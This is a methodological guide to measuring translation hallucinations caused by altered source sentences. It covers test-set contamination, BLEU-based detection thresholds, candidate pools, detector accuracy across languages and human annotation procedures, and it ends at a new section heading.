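Contamination means that test sentences are in a model's training data. It is a minor worry for M2M-100, which came out before FLORES-101 existed. Its training data could include some of the English originals, but not the translations made for FLORES-101. The risk is harder to judge for the GPT models, because their training data ran to September 2021, three months after the FLORES-101 paper appeared, and OpenAI has not published that data.

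Contamination, where a model has been trained on the test set, could hide hallucinations. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a language model that had been trained on FLORES. It scored well from English into Tamil on FLORES but close to zero on two other test sets, so it was largely reproducing memorized translations. They then replaced the Vietnamese source sentences with versions machine-translated from Portuguese, which scored only 31 BLEU against the originals. Bloomz's Tamil output still scored 79 against the references. A typo changes the source much less than this, so a model could pass a perturbation test by reproducing a memorized reference.

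The bias could also go the other way, since memorized sentences were more fragile in Raunak and colleagues' small models. A contaminated model may also pass the check on the original sentence by recalling a memorized translation, even if it can't actually translate the sentence. If a typo then disrupts its recall, the tester records a hallucination.

#### The extraction test

Guerreiro and colleagues tested whether the GPT models could complete a FLORES sentence exactly when given all but its last ten tokens. Some endings are easy to guess, so for comparison they ran the same test on XGLM, a language model whose training data predates FLORES.

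The GPT models completed at most two sentences (about 1 in 1,000) in any target language, and none in most. This was at most one more than XGLM completed. The GPT models completed more of the English sentences, as expected for text from Wikipedia and its sister sites.

This is good evidence against wholesale memorization of the translations, but a model can benefit from having seen a sentence without being able to reproduce it. The test also presents only the target text, whereas contamination seems to do the most damage when it includes both source and translation. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added test sentences to the training data of language models. Adding both source and translation raised scores on those sentences by up to 30 BLEU in an 8-billion-parameter model and by up to about 9 in a 1-billion-parameter model. Adding only one of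 the two had smaller and less consistent effects.

#### Newer test data

As a second check, Guerreiro and colleagues repeated the perturbation test on WMT 2022 data, which postdates the GPT models' training data, and added WMT 2021 data for Hausa and Icelandic. The trends were largely the same as on FLORES. This result is more convincing than the extraction test because it doesn't depend on detecting memorization. However, they warn against comparing absolute rates between pairs on this data, because each pair has its own test set of a different size, whereas FLORES uses the same sentences for every pair.

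Neither check provides much evidence about models trained since. FLORES has been public since 2021, and the WMT 2022 sets are now old enough to be in training data too. Before starting their experiment, Kocyigit and colleagues searched their own mix of public training data and found around 10% of their test examples already in it. They had to remove 900 of 3,036 FLORES examples. A match on either the source or the translation was enough to flag an example, so in some cases only the source may have leaked.

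Contamination also spreads more easily between language pairs when a test set has the same sentences in every language. Tan and colleagues trained a Llama model heavily on FLORES pairs with English on one side. Its BLEU rose by up to 16 points on pairs it had not trained on, because it had memorized the target sentences. Checking only the pair under test could therefore miss contamination.

Tan and colleagues suggest testing for contamination by replacing the names of people and places in the source and checking whether BLEU drops. Replacing all of them lowered Bloomz's score by 10 to 20 points, but it also lowered the uncontaminated Llama's by about 10, because a correct translation of the new names no longer matches the old reference. The drop is therefore informative only when compared with that of a model known to be uncontaminated. A comparison with an unrelated test set in the same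 language pair, like the one that revealed Bloomz's contamination in Tamil, is easier to interpret.

For a recent model, it is safer to run FLORES for comparisons across languages and repeat the test on data published after the model's training cutoff. WMT's yearly releases are a good source. Kocyigit and colleagues contaminated their models with the 2023 sets and used the 2024 sets as clean data. If the models rank differently on the two tests, the newer data is more trustworthy for that comparison.

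### Choices to record

- The test set, its version, the parts used and the number of sentences
- The original and altered source sentences, as files that others can reuse
- Every language pair, with its direction and the reason for including it, and any pair dropped
- The resource level of each language, the thresholds and where the counts came from
- Whether each source sentence is an original or a translation
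- The exact model version and size, and the dates of access for a model behind an online interface
- The decoding method, beam size or randomness setting, and the full prompt for a language model
- The model's training cutoff, the test set's publication date and the result of any contamination check

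## Deciding when an output counts as a hallucination

Most perturbation studies use a two-part rule that a program can apply without anyone reading the outputs. The system must translate the original sentence acceptably, and its output for the altered sentence must be extremely bad. For each source sentence, the tester follows these steps:

1. Translate the original source and score the output against the reference.
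2. Discard the sentence unless the score is above a first threshold. The sentences that remain are candidates.
3. Alter the source and translate it with the same decoding settings.
4. Score the new output, and record a hallucination if the score is below a second, much lower threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every change, noting which change caused each hallucination.

Let y be the reference, y′ the output for the original source, and ỹ the output for the altered one. The tester records a hallucination when

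S(y′, y) > a and S(ỹ, z) < b

Here S is the score, a and b are the thresholds, and z is the text the tester compares the new output with, either the reference y or the original output y′. Studies differ in how they choose all four.

### Three versions of the rule

| Study | Original output | Output after the change | Copies of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raunak and colleagues | Adjusted BLEU above 0.09 against the reference | Adjusted BLEU below 0.01 against the original output | Counted |
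| Xu and colleagues | BLEU above 0.3 against the reference | BLEU below 0.03 against the original output | Excluded if BLEU against the altered source is 0.5 or more |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | spBLEU above 9 against the reference | spBLEU below 3, probably against the reference | Counted |

The first rule comes from the 2018 Google study. The team chose a threshold of 0.09 because, according to *Hallucination*, poor translations tended to score no higher than that. Xu and colleagues chose their thresholds by reading outputs, while Guerreiro and colleagues based theirs on earlier studies. One of these, *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022), required a score of at least 20 BLEU for the original and at most 3 after the change. The spBLEU threshold of 9 looks like Raunak and colleagues' 0.09 on a 100-point scale, but the two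 are not equally strict, because spBLEU counts sequences of three and four tokens and adjusted BLEU does not.

This invented example shows where the rules differ. A German sentence has the reference translation "The old bridge over the river will stay closed to cars until the end of March because of urgent repairs." Suppose one system translates the German closely, as "The old bridge across the river will remain closed to cars until the end of March because of urgent repairs." Another translates it freely, as "The old bridge over the river is shut for vital maintenance, with no traffic allowed before April."

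The close translation shares 18 of its 20 words with the reference, 15 of its 19 two-word sequences, 12 of its 18 three-word sequences and 9 of its 17 four-word sequences. BLEU is the fourth root of the product of these fractions, with a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. The close translation scores 0.71 and the free one 0.24. Their adjusted BLEU scores are 0.74 and 0.12. Both translations therefore qualify under the first and third rules, but the free one falls below Xu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3.

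The next table gives the second score for four possible outputs after the tester adds a stray word to the German. These calculations ignore capitals and punctuation and treat each word as one token, so BLEU and spBLEU differ only in scale. Adjusted BLEU uses weights of 1.0 and 0.8.

| Original output | Output after the change | Raunak and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Guerreiro and colleagues |
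|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Our guests praised helpful staff and a generous breakfast. | 0: counted | 0: counted | 0: counted |
| Close | The altered German sentence, copied | 0: counted | 0, but a copy: not counted | 0: counted |
| Close | The staff were friendly and the rooms were clean, but we left early because of noise from a nearby nightclub. | 0.02: not counted | 0.05: not counted | 4.6: not counted |
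| Free | Urgent repairs will keep this ageing crossing closed to cars until the end of March. | 0: counted | Not a candidate | 38: not counted |

The nightclub sentence is as detached as the breakfast one, but it doesn't meet any of the three rules' criteria because it shares "because of" and two uses of "the" with the bridge sentence. With the other published weights for adjusted BLEU, 0.8 and 0.2, it would score 0.15, which is above the 0.09 needed to count as an acceptable original translation. Reports that use adjusted BLEU therefore need to state the weights.

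### The reference or the original output?

The fourth output is a correct translation. It scores 38 against the reference but only 2.3 against the free translation, because it shares only one word with the latter. Whether it counts as a hallucination therefore depends on which text it is compared with.

Guerreiro and colleagues do not say which text they scored the perturbed translation against. They refer to its "quality score" and define the phenomenon as a large drop in quality, which suggests the reference. Ferrando and colleagues likewise describe scoring the two translations separately. The instructions that Guerreiro and colleagues released with their code do not settle the question because they cover only natural hallucinations. Readers could easily interpret the procedure differently. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) follows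 it but describes the target as "drastically different translations" of the original and altered inputs, which sounds more like a comparison of the two outputs.

Comparing the outputs with each other measures how much the translation changed, but a change can be harmless or even an improvement. Comparing with the reference measures quality more directly, but it can exaggerate a small change when the original translation only just qualifies. For example, a 30-token output might share eight tokens with the reference, four of them in a row. If the system changes the middle two of those four, spBLEU falls from 9.2 to 1.9, although the two outputs are almost identical.

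A tester can avoid both errors by counting a hallucination only when both scores are below the threshold. The two comparisons will usually agree when the original translation is close to the reference.

### The shared candidate pool

A study of one system can use every sentence that passes the first threshold as a candidate. If a study of several systems did this, each system would be tested on different sentences, and one that translated only easy sentences well would face an easier test. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore built one pool per language pair. They kept the sentences on which every model scored above 9 spBLEU, ranked them by the models' average score, and took the top 20%. They say this gives the same sample size for every pair, which is true only if the 20% is of the whole test set, or about 400 sentences.

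This makes the comparison between models fair, but it has costs. One is that a single weak model can disqualify a sentence for all the others. The spBLEU scores of the four encoder-decoder models on the full set, translating from English, show how much this can matter:

| Model | Tamil | Welsh | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 43.3 |
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 5.5 | 3.3 | 42.3 |
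| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 5.1 | 14.3 | 49.2 |
| M2M-100, 12 billion | 3.9 | 26.5 | 51.6 |

The study has no perturbation results for Tamil, even from the model that handled it best, because too few sentences qualified for the test. The largest model was the worst of the four at Tamil, and many more sentences would probably have qualified if SMaLL100 had been the only model tested.

Welsh stayed in, but the largest model was tested only on Welsh sentences that the smallest model could also translate tolerably. Repeating the test without the smallest model would change the pool of sentences, so the largest model's hallucination rate could rise or fall even though the model was the same. Because of this dependence, which Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge, readers cannot directly compare rates from two studies that tested different sets of systems, even if both studies started with the same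 sentences.

The pool also makes "acceptable" mean different things in different languages. A score of 9 is easy to reach in French, and after ranking, the French candidates are almost certainly much better translations than the Welsh ones. A difference in rates between French and Welsh may partly reflect this gap in quality.

Finally, the test excludes the weakest translations. At least four-fifths of the sentences in each pair are outside the pool. The test also omits some languages that the models translate poorly. Guerreiro and colleagues looked for natural hallucinations in Azerbaijani and Pashto, where the four models score between 4 and 13 spBLEU when translating from English, but did not include either language in the perturbation test. They cover bad translations of unaltered text in their separate study of natural hallucinations, where some directions had rates well above 10%. Separating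 the two is sensible, but it means that a low rate under perturbation is weak evidence of how a model behaves on sentences it translates poorly.

One of their findings seems to suggest that the selection does little harm. Among the outputs they tested, the correlation between the original translation's score and whether the altered sentence caused a hallucination was only −0.03 to −0.01, depending on the model. But any correlation with a very rare event is small. If p is the share of outputs that are hallucinations, and d is the gap between the average original scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations, the correlation is

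r = d × √(p(1 − p))

When one output in a thousand is a hallucination, even a large gap of one standard deviation gives a correlation of about 0.03 in magnitude. The reported figures are therefore compatible with weaker translations being noticeably more fragile.

A random sample of the sentences that pass would be better than the top 20%, because it would include translations of middling quality while keeping the number of sentences equal and the comparison between models fair. Testers could also report each model's rate on both the shared pool and its own full set of candidates.

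### How much the thresholds matter

Shi and colleagues required the original translation to have a BLEU above 0.5, which is stricter than any of the three rules above. But they used a looser second threshold, flagging any output that scored below 0.1 after a deletion, and then sorted the flagged outputs by hand. After character deletions, only 18 of the 96 outputs flagged for their smaller English-to-Chinese model were severe errors, as were 33 of the 119 flagged for the larger model. In the rest, the models had mistranslated just the damaged word.

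Counting every flagged output would have raised the smaller model's error rate from 0.12% to 0.65%. The proportion of false alarms also depends on the model. After the smaller model was retrained without English text on the Chinese side, 63 outputs fell below the threshold, but only five of them were severe errors.

Correct paraphrases can also cause false alarms. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) found that even minor rephrasings that preserve meaning can lower BLEU sharply. A stricter second threshold reduces these false alarms, but it also misses more of the detached outputs that share a few common words with the comparison text.

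*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) suggests a way to choose the threshold from data. The study used sentence embeddings to measure the similarity between outputs and references. It then shuffled the references and compared each output with the wrong one to estimate what score an unrelated text would get. The scores for these mismatched pairs clustered near zero.

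The same method works with spBLEU. A tester can score each reference against the reference for another sentence and count the pairs that score below 3. If only 70% of pairs in a language do, the test will miss roughly 30% of fully detached outputs in that language. Languages differ in how often they repeat articles, prepositions and endings, so this check is worth doing for each target language before comparing hallucination rates.

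Another option is to measure meaning instead of word overlap. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) detects hallucinations with BLASER 2.0-QE, a model that rates how similar a source and its translation are in meaning, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for equivalent. It needs no reference translation and should not penalise a good paraphrase. The tester must still choose a threshold, and the model may be less accurate in languages with little training data.

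Once the translations exist, recalculating the rates with several thresholds takes almost no extra work, whatever the score. If one model hallucinates more than another at a threshold of 3 but less at 2 or 5, the ranking isn't reliable.

### Short sentences

Short outputs contain few three- and four-word sequences, so one wrong word can change all of them. Shi and colleagues give the example of "Occupational health and occupational risks". With the "l" missing from "health", the model produced Chinese for "occupational ethics and occupational dangers", which is wrong but still mostly related to the source.

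Without an adjustment, BLEU is zero whenever an output shares no four-word sequence with the comparison text. A five-word output with only its middle word wrong would score zero, the same as a sentence about something else. To avoid this, many programs use smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small number. The settings that Guerreiro and colleagues report include exponential smoothing, which treats the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. The five-word output then scores 30 out of 100.

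Smoothing creates the opposite problem for detached outputs. If an output of n tokens is at least as long as the comparison text and shares exactly one token with it, its score is

100 × [1/n × 1/(2(n−1)) × 1/(4(n−2)) × 1/(8(n−3))]^¼

This comes to 3.1 for 13 tokens and 2.8 for 14. So an output of 4 to 13 tokens that shares a single token, even just the full stop, scores above 3 however unrelated it is. Longer outputs can also score above 3. For example, a 30-token output scores 3.1 if it shares five tokens and two of them are adjacent in both texts.

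Most FLORES sentences are long enough to avoid the first problem, but headlines, menu items or chat messages would not be. Testers should state the smoothing method, set a minimum length, and use a human reader or a meaning-based score to judge shorter outputs.

### Outputs that are wrong, copied or in the wrong language

An output can score very low and still be related to the source. In one example from Guerreiro and colleagues, the source sentence says that fish often die because of high concentrations of a toxin in the water. When a stray "be" was added to the front, a GPT model's Bengali translation said that fish are at risk of problems due to high levels of salt. The paper lists this as a hallucination, but although it is a serious mistranslation, the model clearly used the source. In the same test, the model turned a sentence about the use of Italian and Latin into a Croatian remark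 about mysterious figures behind the Spartacist Alliance, which counts as one hallucination, the same as the fish translation.

Guerreiro and colleagues found that their separate detector for natural hallucinations would also flag more than 85% of the outputs that the two-part rule counts as hallucinations. The rest were usually severe mistranslations, copies of the source or off-target text. Human annotators later gave a similar figure.

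A study needs to decide explicitly whether outputs that copy the source count as hallucinations. The 2018 Google team counted outputs that stayed largely in the source language, as well as those that jumped to the end of the sentence. Raunak and colleagues exclude copies and shortened outputs from their natural hallucinations, but their rule for perturbed sources excludes neither. The same copied sentence could therefore count as a hallucination after a typo is added to the source, but not before. Xu and colleagues' filter avoids this inconsistency by excluding copies, but it does not exclude text in a third language.

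Off-target outputs are harder to count consistently, because their scores depend on how closely the output language is related to the intended one. If a system writes English instead of Bengali, almost nothing matches the reference and the output counts as a hallucination. If it writes Spanish instead of Asturian, the same mistake may well score above 3 and not be counted, because the two languages share many words, such as "de" and "la".

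*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between detachment from the instruction, such as answering in the wrong language, and detachment from the source. A tester can make much the same distinction by running a language identifier and Xu and colleagues' copy filter on every output, including those above the second threshold, and reporting copies and off-target text separately. For closely related languages such as Spanish and Asturian, a speaker should check a sample of the identifier's decisions.

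## Checking the labels against people and other detectors

The two-part rule uses only word overlap to flag outputs, and Guerreiro and colleagues noted that earlier studies had relied on it without properly checking it. They hired annotators through the freelance site Upwork, at $20 to $30 an hour, to read 223 of the outputs the rule had flagged, more than half of the total. The outputs were in ten languages: Asturian, Bengali, Greek, Hausa, Hebrew, Hindi, Swahili, Tagalog, Turkish and Vietnamese.

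The annotators confirmed 194 of the 223 (87%) as hallucinations. Another 19 (9%) had other errors, such as mistranslations or missing text, and 10 (4%) were correct. An output counted as a hallucination if it contained text detached from the source, so the 194 may include some that were only partly detached.

These figures measure precision, the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations, but not recall, the share of all hallucinations that the rule flags. The nightclub sentence in the earlier example scored 4.6 spBLEU, so no annotator would have seen it.

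The 87% is also an average over ten languages, none of them high-resource, with about 22 outputs each. If annotators confirmed 19 of 22 in one language, the true precision there could be from about 67% to 95%. The check is good evidence that most flagged outputs are real hallucinations, but it is too small to show that the rule works equally well in every language.

### Estimating how many hallucinations the rule misses

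To estimate recall, annotators also have to read outputs that the rule did not flag. A simple random sample is inefficient, because a few hundred unflagged outputs may contain no hallucinations at all. It is better to sort the outputs into groups by how suspicious they look, read a larger share of the suspicious ones, and weight the results. If a group contains N outputs and annotators find h hallucinations among the n they read, then

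estimated hallucinations in the group = N × h / n

Suppose a test produces 4,000 outputs for one language pair:

| Group | Outputs | Read | Hallucinations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the rule | 20 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Not flagged, but suspicious to another detector | 180 | 90 | 6 | 12 |
| All others | 3,800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 17 out of 29, or 59%. However, the sample of 200 outputs contained no hallucinations, and the other 3,600 could contain some. When a random sample of n contains no cases, the true share could be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Here that is 1.5%, or 57 hallucinations, which would lower recall to 20%. Reading 1,000 of these outputs and finding none would raise this lower limit to about 42%. Both limits ignore the uncertainty in the middle group.

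Most of the outputs people read therefore look fine. Most testers couldn't do this for 31 language pairs, but they could do it for one or two pairs at each resource level.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) built *HalOmi*, a set of annotated translations, from a similar mixture of samples. They drew some translations uniformly at random, drew others with higher odds if several detectors had scored them as suspicious, and took the rest from those with the worst scores. This is a good way to collect examples, but estimating recall also requires recording each output's chance of selection.

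### How the external detectors work

External detectors need only the source and the output, so they work with any translation system. Other detectors, such as ALTI+ and Xu and colleagues' classifier, use the translation model's internal calculations.

The simplest external detector looks for oscillation. Guerreiro and colleagues count how many times the output's most frequent four-word sequence occurs, do the same for the source, and flag the output if its count is at least 2 higher. Comparing with the source helps avoid flagging translations of lists or song lyrics, which repeat phrases for good reason. They report perfect precision on annotated German-English outputs.

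A margin of 2 misses mild cases. "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" contains "is the name of" only twice. If the German source repeats nothing, the difference is 1 and the output is not flagged. A single repeated word has to occur six times in a row to reach the margin.

Sentence-similarity detectors use an encoder such as LaBSE or LASER. The tester calculates the cosine similarity between the source's embedding u and the output's embedding v,

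similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

and flags the output if the result is below a threshold. In a perturbation test, v should be compared with the embedding of the unaltered source, so that the typos do not affect the detector. A copy of the source gets a similarity close to 1, because the two texts are almost identical, so testers need to look for copies separately.

Quality-estimation models such as COMET-QE and CometKiwi predict a human rating without a reference, and the tester again flags outputs that score below a threshold. Guerreiro and colleagues instead used high CometKiwi and LaBSE scores to remove false alarms. When ALTI+ flagged an output as detached, they removed the flag if either score was in the range of the top 10% of translations on high-resource test sets.

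An entailment model estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another. A good translation and its source should each follow from the other, so the tester multiplies the probabilities for the two directions. The product also penalises omissions, because a source does not follow from a translation that covers only half of it.

Finally, a tester can give a large language model a definition of hallucination, the source and the output, and prompt it to label the output. The label needs no threshold, but it can depend on the wording of the prompt.

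### Accuracy on one well-studied pair

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) tested most of these detectors on the 3,415 labelled German-English translations from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. The AUC in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random non-hallucination, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The precision columns give the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is loose enough to flag 90% of the hallucinations.

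| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 26% | 0.99 | 70% |
| Entailment model | 0.91 | 24% | 0.99 | 60% |
| LASER | 0.79 | 14% | 0.91 | 21% |
| COMET-QE | 0.70 | 14% | 0.66 | 6% |

LaBSE was the only detector that clearly ranked full hallucinations below partial ones and partial ones below everything else. Dale and colleagues attribute this to its training on ranking candidate translations of a sentence. COMET-QE gave hallucinations and milder errors similar scores, probably because its training data contained few terrible translations.

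Even LaBSE, with a precision of 26%, raised about three false alarms for every hallucination it caught, in a collection where about one translation in ten was a hallucination. At that threshold, it flagged over a quarter of the translations that were not hallucinations. At the same rates, on 10,000 ordinary outputs containing ten hallucinations, it would flag nine of the hallucinations and about 2,700 other outputs. The real number of false alarms would be lower, because earlier detectors had picked the 3,415 translations in the collection for looking suspicious. But an AUC above 0.9 is not enough for measuring a rare event without human review.

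### Accuracy across languages

HalOmi covers 18 translation directions and uses outputs from NLLB-200, a Meta translation model for about 200 languages. Professional translators labelled between 144 and 197 translations in each direction. Dale and colleagues took pairs of translations with different severity labels and scored each detector by the share of pairs it put in the right order. This score extends AUC to several levels of severity. The best detector averaged 0.89 in high-resource directions and 0.79 in low-resource ones.

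*Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues, 2024) used 16 of these directions as a test set and the other two, between English and German, to choose prompts and thresholds. The table's BLASER 2.0-QE column comes from this later study and covers only hallucinations. The other detector scores come from HalOmi and cover hallucinations and omissions together, so scores are best compared down a column.

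| Direction | Hallucinations in sample | BLASER 2.0-QE | LaBSE | COMET-QE | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Arabic | 6% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Arabic to English | 15% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| English to Russian | 3% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Russian to English | 8% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| English to Spanish | 14% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Spanish to English | 21% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
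| English to Chinese | 18% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Chinese to English | 20% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| English to Kashmiri | 40% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Kashmiri to English | 41% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| English to Yoruba | 15% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Yoruba to English | 15% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| English to Manipuri | 60% | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
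| Manipuri to English | 72% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Spanish to Yoruba | 36% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Yoruba to Spanish | 47% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

LaBSE's score ranges from 0.89 for English to Chinese down to 0.57 for Kashmiri to English, and the entailment model performs close to chance in most of the low-resource directions. Dale and colleagues expected this, because these models were trained on little text in those languages. A detector that did very well on German-English can be almost useless for other language pairs.

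Some scores are based on very few cases. The English-Russian sample, for example, contains only five hallucinations, so one or two could change its score considerably. The sampling also favoured suspicious translations, so the percentages in the table are not hallucination rates.

All of these outputs were translations of unaltered text. Dale and colleagues also provoked hallucinations by weakening the connection between NLLB's encoder and decoder, and this changed how the detectors ranked. COMET-QE, for example, fell from 0.75 to 0.71, while LaBSE rose from 0.78 to 0.82. They altered the model rather than the source text, but the result is still a good reason to check a detector on outputs from the perturbation test.

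### Language models as judges

Benkirane and colleagues asked eight language models whether each translation contained a hallucination. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for guessing. Plain accuracy would be misleading, since a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 97% of the English-Russian sample.

In high-resource directions, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.63, compared with 0.46 for BLASER 2.0-QE. In low-resource directions, the best judge, Claude Sonnet, did only about as well as BLASER. For Yoruba to Spanish, BLASER and six of the other methods performed close to chance. Simple embedding similarity did best for Arabic, Russian and Chinese into English.

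The judges looked much worse at ranking severity, where BLASER averaged 0.81 and no judge exceeded 0.65. Some of their scores were far below 0.5, which suggests that the calculation counted ties as mistakes. Judges limited to four labels produce many ties, so this comparison is probably unfair to them.

Choosing the prompts and thresholds on English and German alone may also have hurt the results for other languages. On that pair, Mistral's score ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 depending on the prompt, while Claude Sonnet's stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures probably understate what a judge can do now. A tester should still measure whether the gap between languages has closed.

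*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra et al., 2025) compared open language models with an entailment model on English-German and English-French. Each question presented a source and two translations, and the model had to pick the translation with the hallucination. The better of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B beat the entailment model in every direction except French to English. This task is easier than flagging hallucinations in single translations, because exactly one of the two translations is always bad. Most of the errors were small changes, such as a wrong number or a missing negation, which a perturbation test would not count as hallucinations.

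### Newer results on real and artificial errors

Fluent language models have made some hallucinations harder to detect. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe commercial translation problems such as a Dutch output that added "of North Korea" to a sentence about an unnamed country's missile programme. LaBSE could not reliably detect such short, on-topic additions, and the company's own quality-estimation models also missed some. Vasileva and Sim therefore tried a word aligner, which matches output words to source words, and flagged any run of two or three output words without a match. Small additions fall outside the definition of hallucination under perturbation, so missing them matters less in a perturbation test than in everyday use.

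Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, trained a detector for Sinhala-English by corrupting English reference translations, for example by swapping names, changing numbers and replacing words with their opposites. On a balanced test set of artificial errors, the detector scored an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96 for whole sentences. They then ran it on 1,485 real translations from each of eight systems, and it flagged 51 from the smaller NLLB model and 433 from OPUS-MT. They warn that these are not verified hallucinations and that thresholds tuned on balanced artificial data flag too many real outputs.

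A rough calculation supports the warning. The detector flagged 4.5% of the correct reference translations in its test set. At that rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms on 1,485 real outputs, more than the total number of flags for the smaller NLLB model. The counts may still identify the weakest systems, but they cannot show that the best one hallucinated even once.

To check whether the detector used the source, they paired correct English translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences, and the detector flagged every pair. This check is worth copying because, like the shuffled-reference check for spBLEU thresholds, it is easy to run in every language, and a detector that misses many mismatched pairs will also miss fully detached hallucinations.

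A fair comparison of detectors across languages also requires the same content in each language. Ralethe and Buys (2026) built a benchmark that meets this requirement for English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho, although it tests factual errors in generated text rather than translation. HalOmi's comments from Wikipedia discussion pages differ between source languages, so some of the variation in its scores may come from the text.

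### How an uneven detector distorts comparisons

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs in each of two language pairs, and 100 in each are hallucinations. The detector handles the first target language better than the second.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucinations | 100 | 100 |
| Hallucinations flagged | 90 | 54 |
| Other outputs flagged | 10 | 6 |
| Measured rate | 1.0% | 0.6% |
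| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 54% |

The system appears to hallucinate far more often in pair A, although the true rates are the same. Reading the flagged outputs would not reveal the problem, because annotators would confirm 90% of them in both pairs. The tester needs recall as well:

estimated hallucinations = flagged outputs × precision / recall

This gives 100 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 100 for pair A and 60 × 0.9 / 0.54 = 100 for pair B.

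False alarms can push the result in the opposite direction. If the detector also flagged 1.5% of the good outputs in pair B, that would add about 149 false alarms to the 54 real hallucinations. The measured rate would be 2.0%, and pair B would look twice as bad as pair A. In general,

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

When hallucinations are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are hallucinations. So a tester who knows only that a detector is less accurate in Yoruba cannot tell whether the measured hallucination rate for Yoruba is too high or too low.

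Recall can also differ between language pairs because the types of hallucination differ. According to *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022), almost all the hallucinations in its Nepali-English data were oscillatory, while almost all those in its Romanian-English data were fully detached. Counting repeated phrases would catch many of the Nepali-English hallucinations and hardly any of the Romanian-English ones, even if the true rates were equal. The same problem can affect two models in one language pair if one tends to repeat phrases and the other tends to refuse to translate.

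### Combining a cheap filter with human review

The filter's job is to decide which outputs people read, and the final labels come from the readers. A workable procedure for each language pair is:

1. Run a language identifier and a copy filter on every output.
2. Apply the two-part rule and the repeated-phrase count, and score every output with a similarity or quality model that supports the language. Compare outputs with the unaltered source.
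3. Send annotators every output that the rule or the repeated-phrase count flags, along with every copy and off-target output.
4. Add a random sample from the most suspicious 5% of the remaining outputs. A percentage is safer than a fixed similarity threshold, because the same score can mean different things in different languages.
5. Add a random sample of everything else, and record the size of each group.
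6. Mix in some correct translations and some mismatched references as controls. Shuffle everything, and hide the name of the system and the reason for selecting each output.
7. Have two people label each output independently and a third settle disagreements. If money is short, do this for a sample and report how often the two agreed.
8. Weight the results by group, as in the recall estimate above.

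In HalOmi, one translator labelled each text and another reviewed the labels. This is cheaper, but a reviewer who sees the first label may be inclined to accept it, so the tester learns less about how ambiguous the cases are.

Annotators also need a clear way to tell a hallucination from a mistranslation. Dale and colleagues told theirs to ask whether a wrong word in the output belongs to the same general category of meaning as a word in the source, whether the two are semantically connected, and whether there is a reasonable theory of how one led to the other. The word is a hallucination only if every answer is no. By this test, the Bengali output about fish and salty water is a mistranslation, because salt and a toxin are both substances that can harm fish in high concentrations.

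Instructions for a perturbation test could read as follows:

- Read the unaltered source first, then the output. Mark every part of the output that has no basis in the source, using the three questions for doubtful words.
- Choose "full hallucination" if all but one or two words are unrelated to the source, and "partial hallucination" if at least three words are unrelated but a substantial part is not.
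- Choose "oscillation" if the output is inadequate and wrongly repeats words or phrases.
- Choose "other error" for mistranslations, omissions and one or two unrelated words.
- Choose "copy or wrong language" or "unintelligible" where they apply, even if the output also fits another label.
- Choose "correct" for any adequate translation, however different its wording is from the reference.
- Now read the altered source. If the output translates it accurately, such as "log history" for a misspelled "long history", make a note of this and do not mark it as a hallucination.

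Dale and colleagues discarded unintelligible and wrong-language outputs because these don't mislead readers the way a fluent hallucination does. A perturbation test should keep them as separate categories, since a small change to the source may have caused them.

Before starting, HalOmi's annotators had to pass a test of 15 translations. The pass mark was 96%, and they could retake the test once after feedback. It contained three full hallucinations, four partial ones, two with only one or two hallucinated words, five mistranslations and one incomprehensible sentence. Including so many mistranslations makes sense, since annotators are most likely to confuse these errors with hallucinations.

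## Calculating and reporting the rate for each language pair

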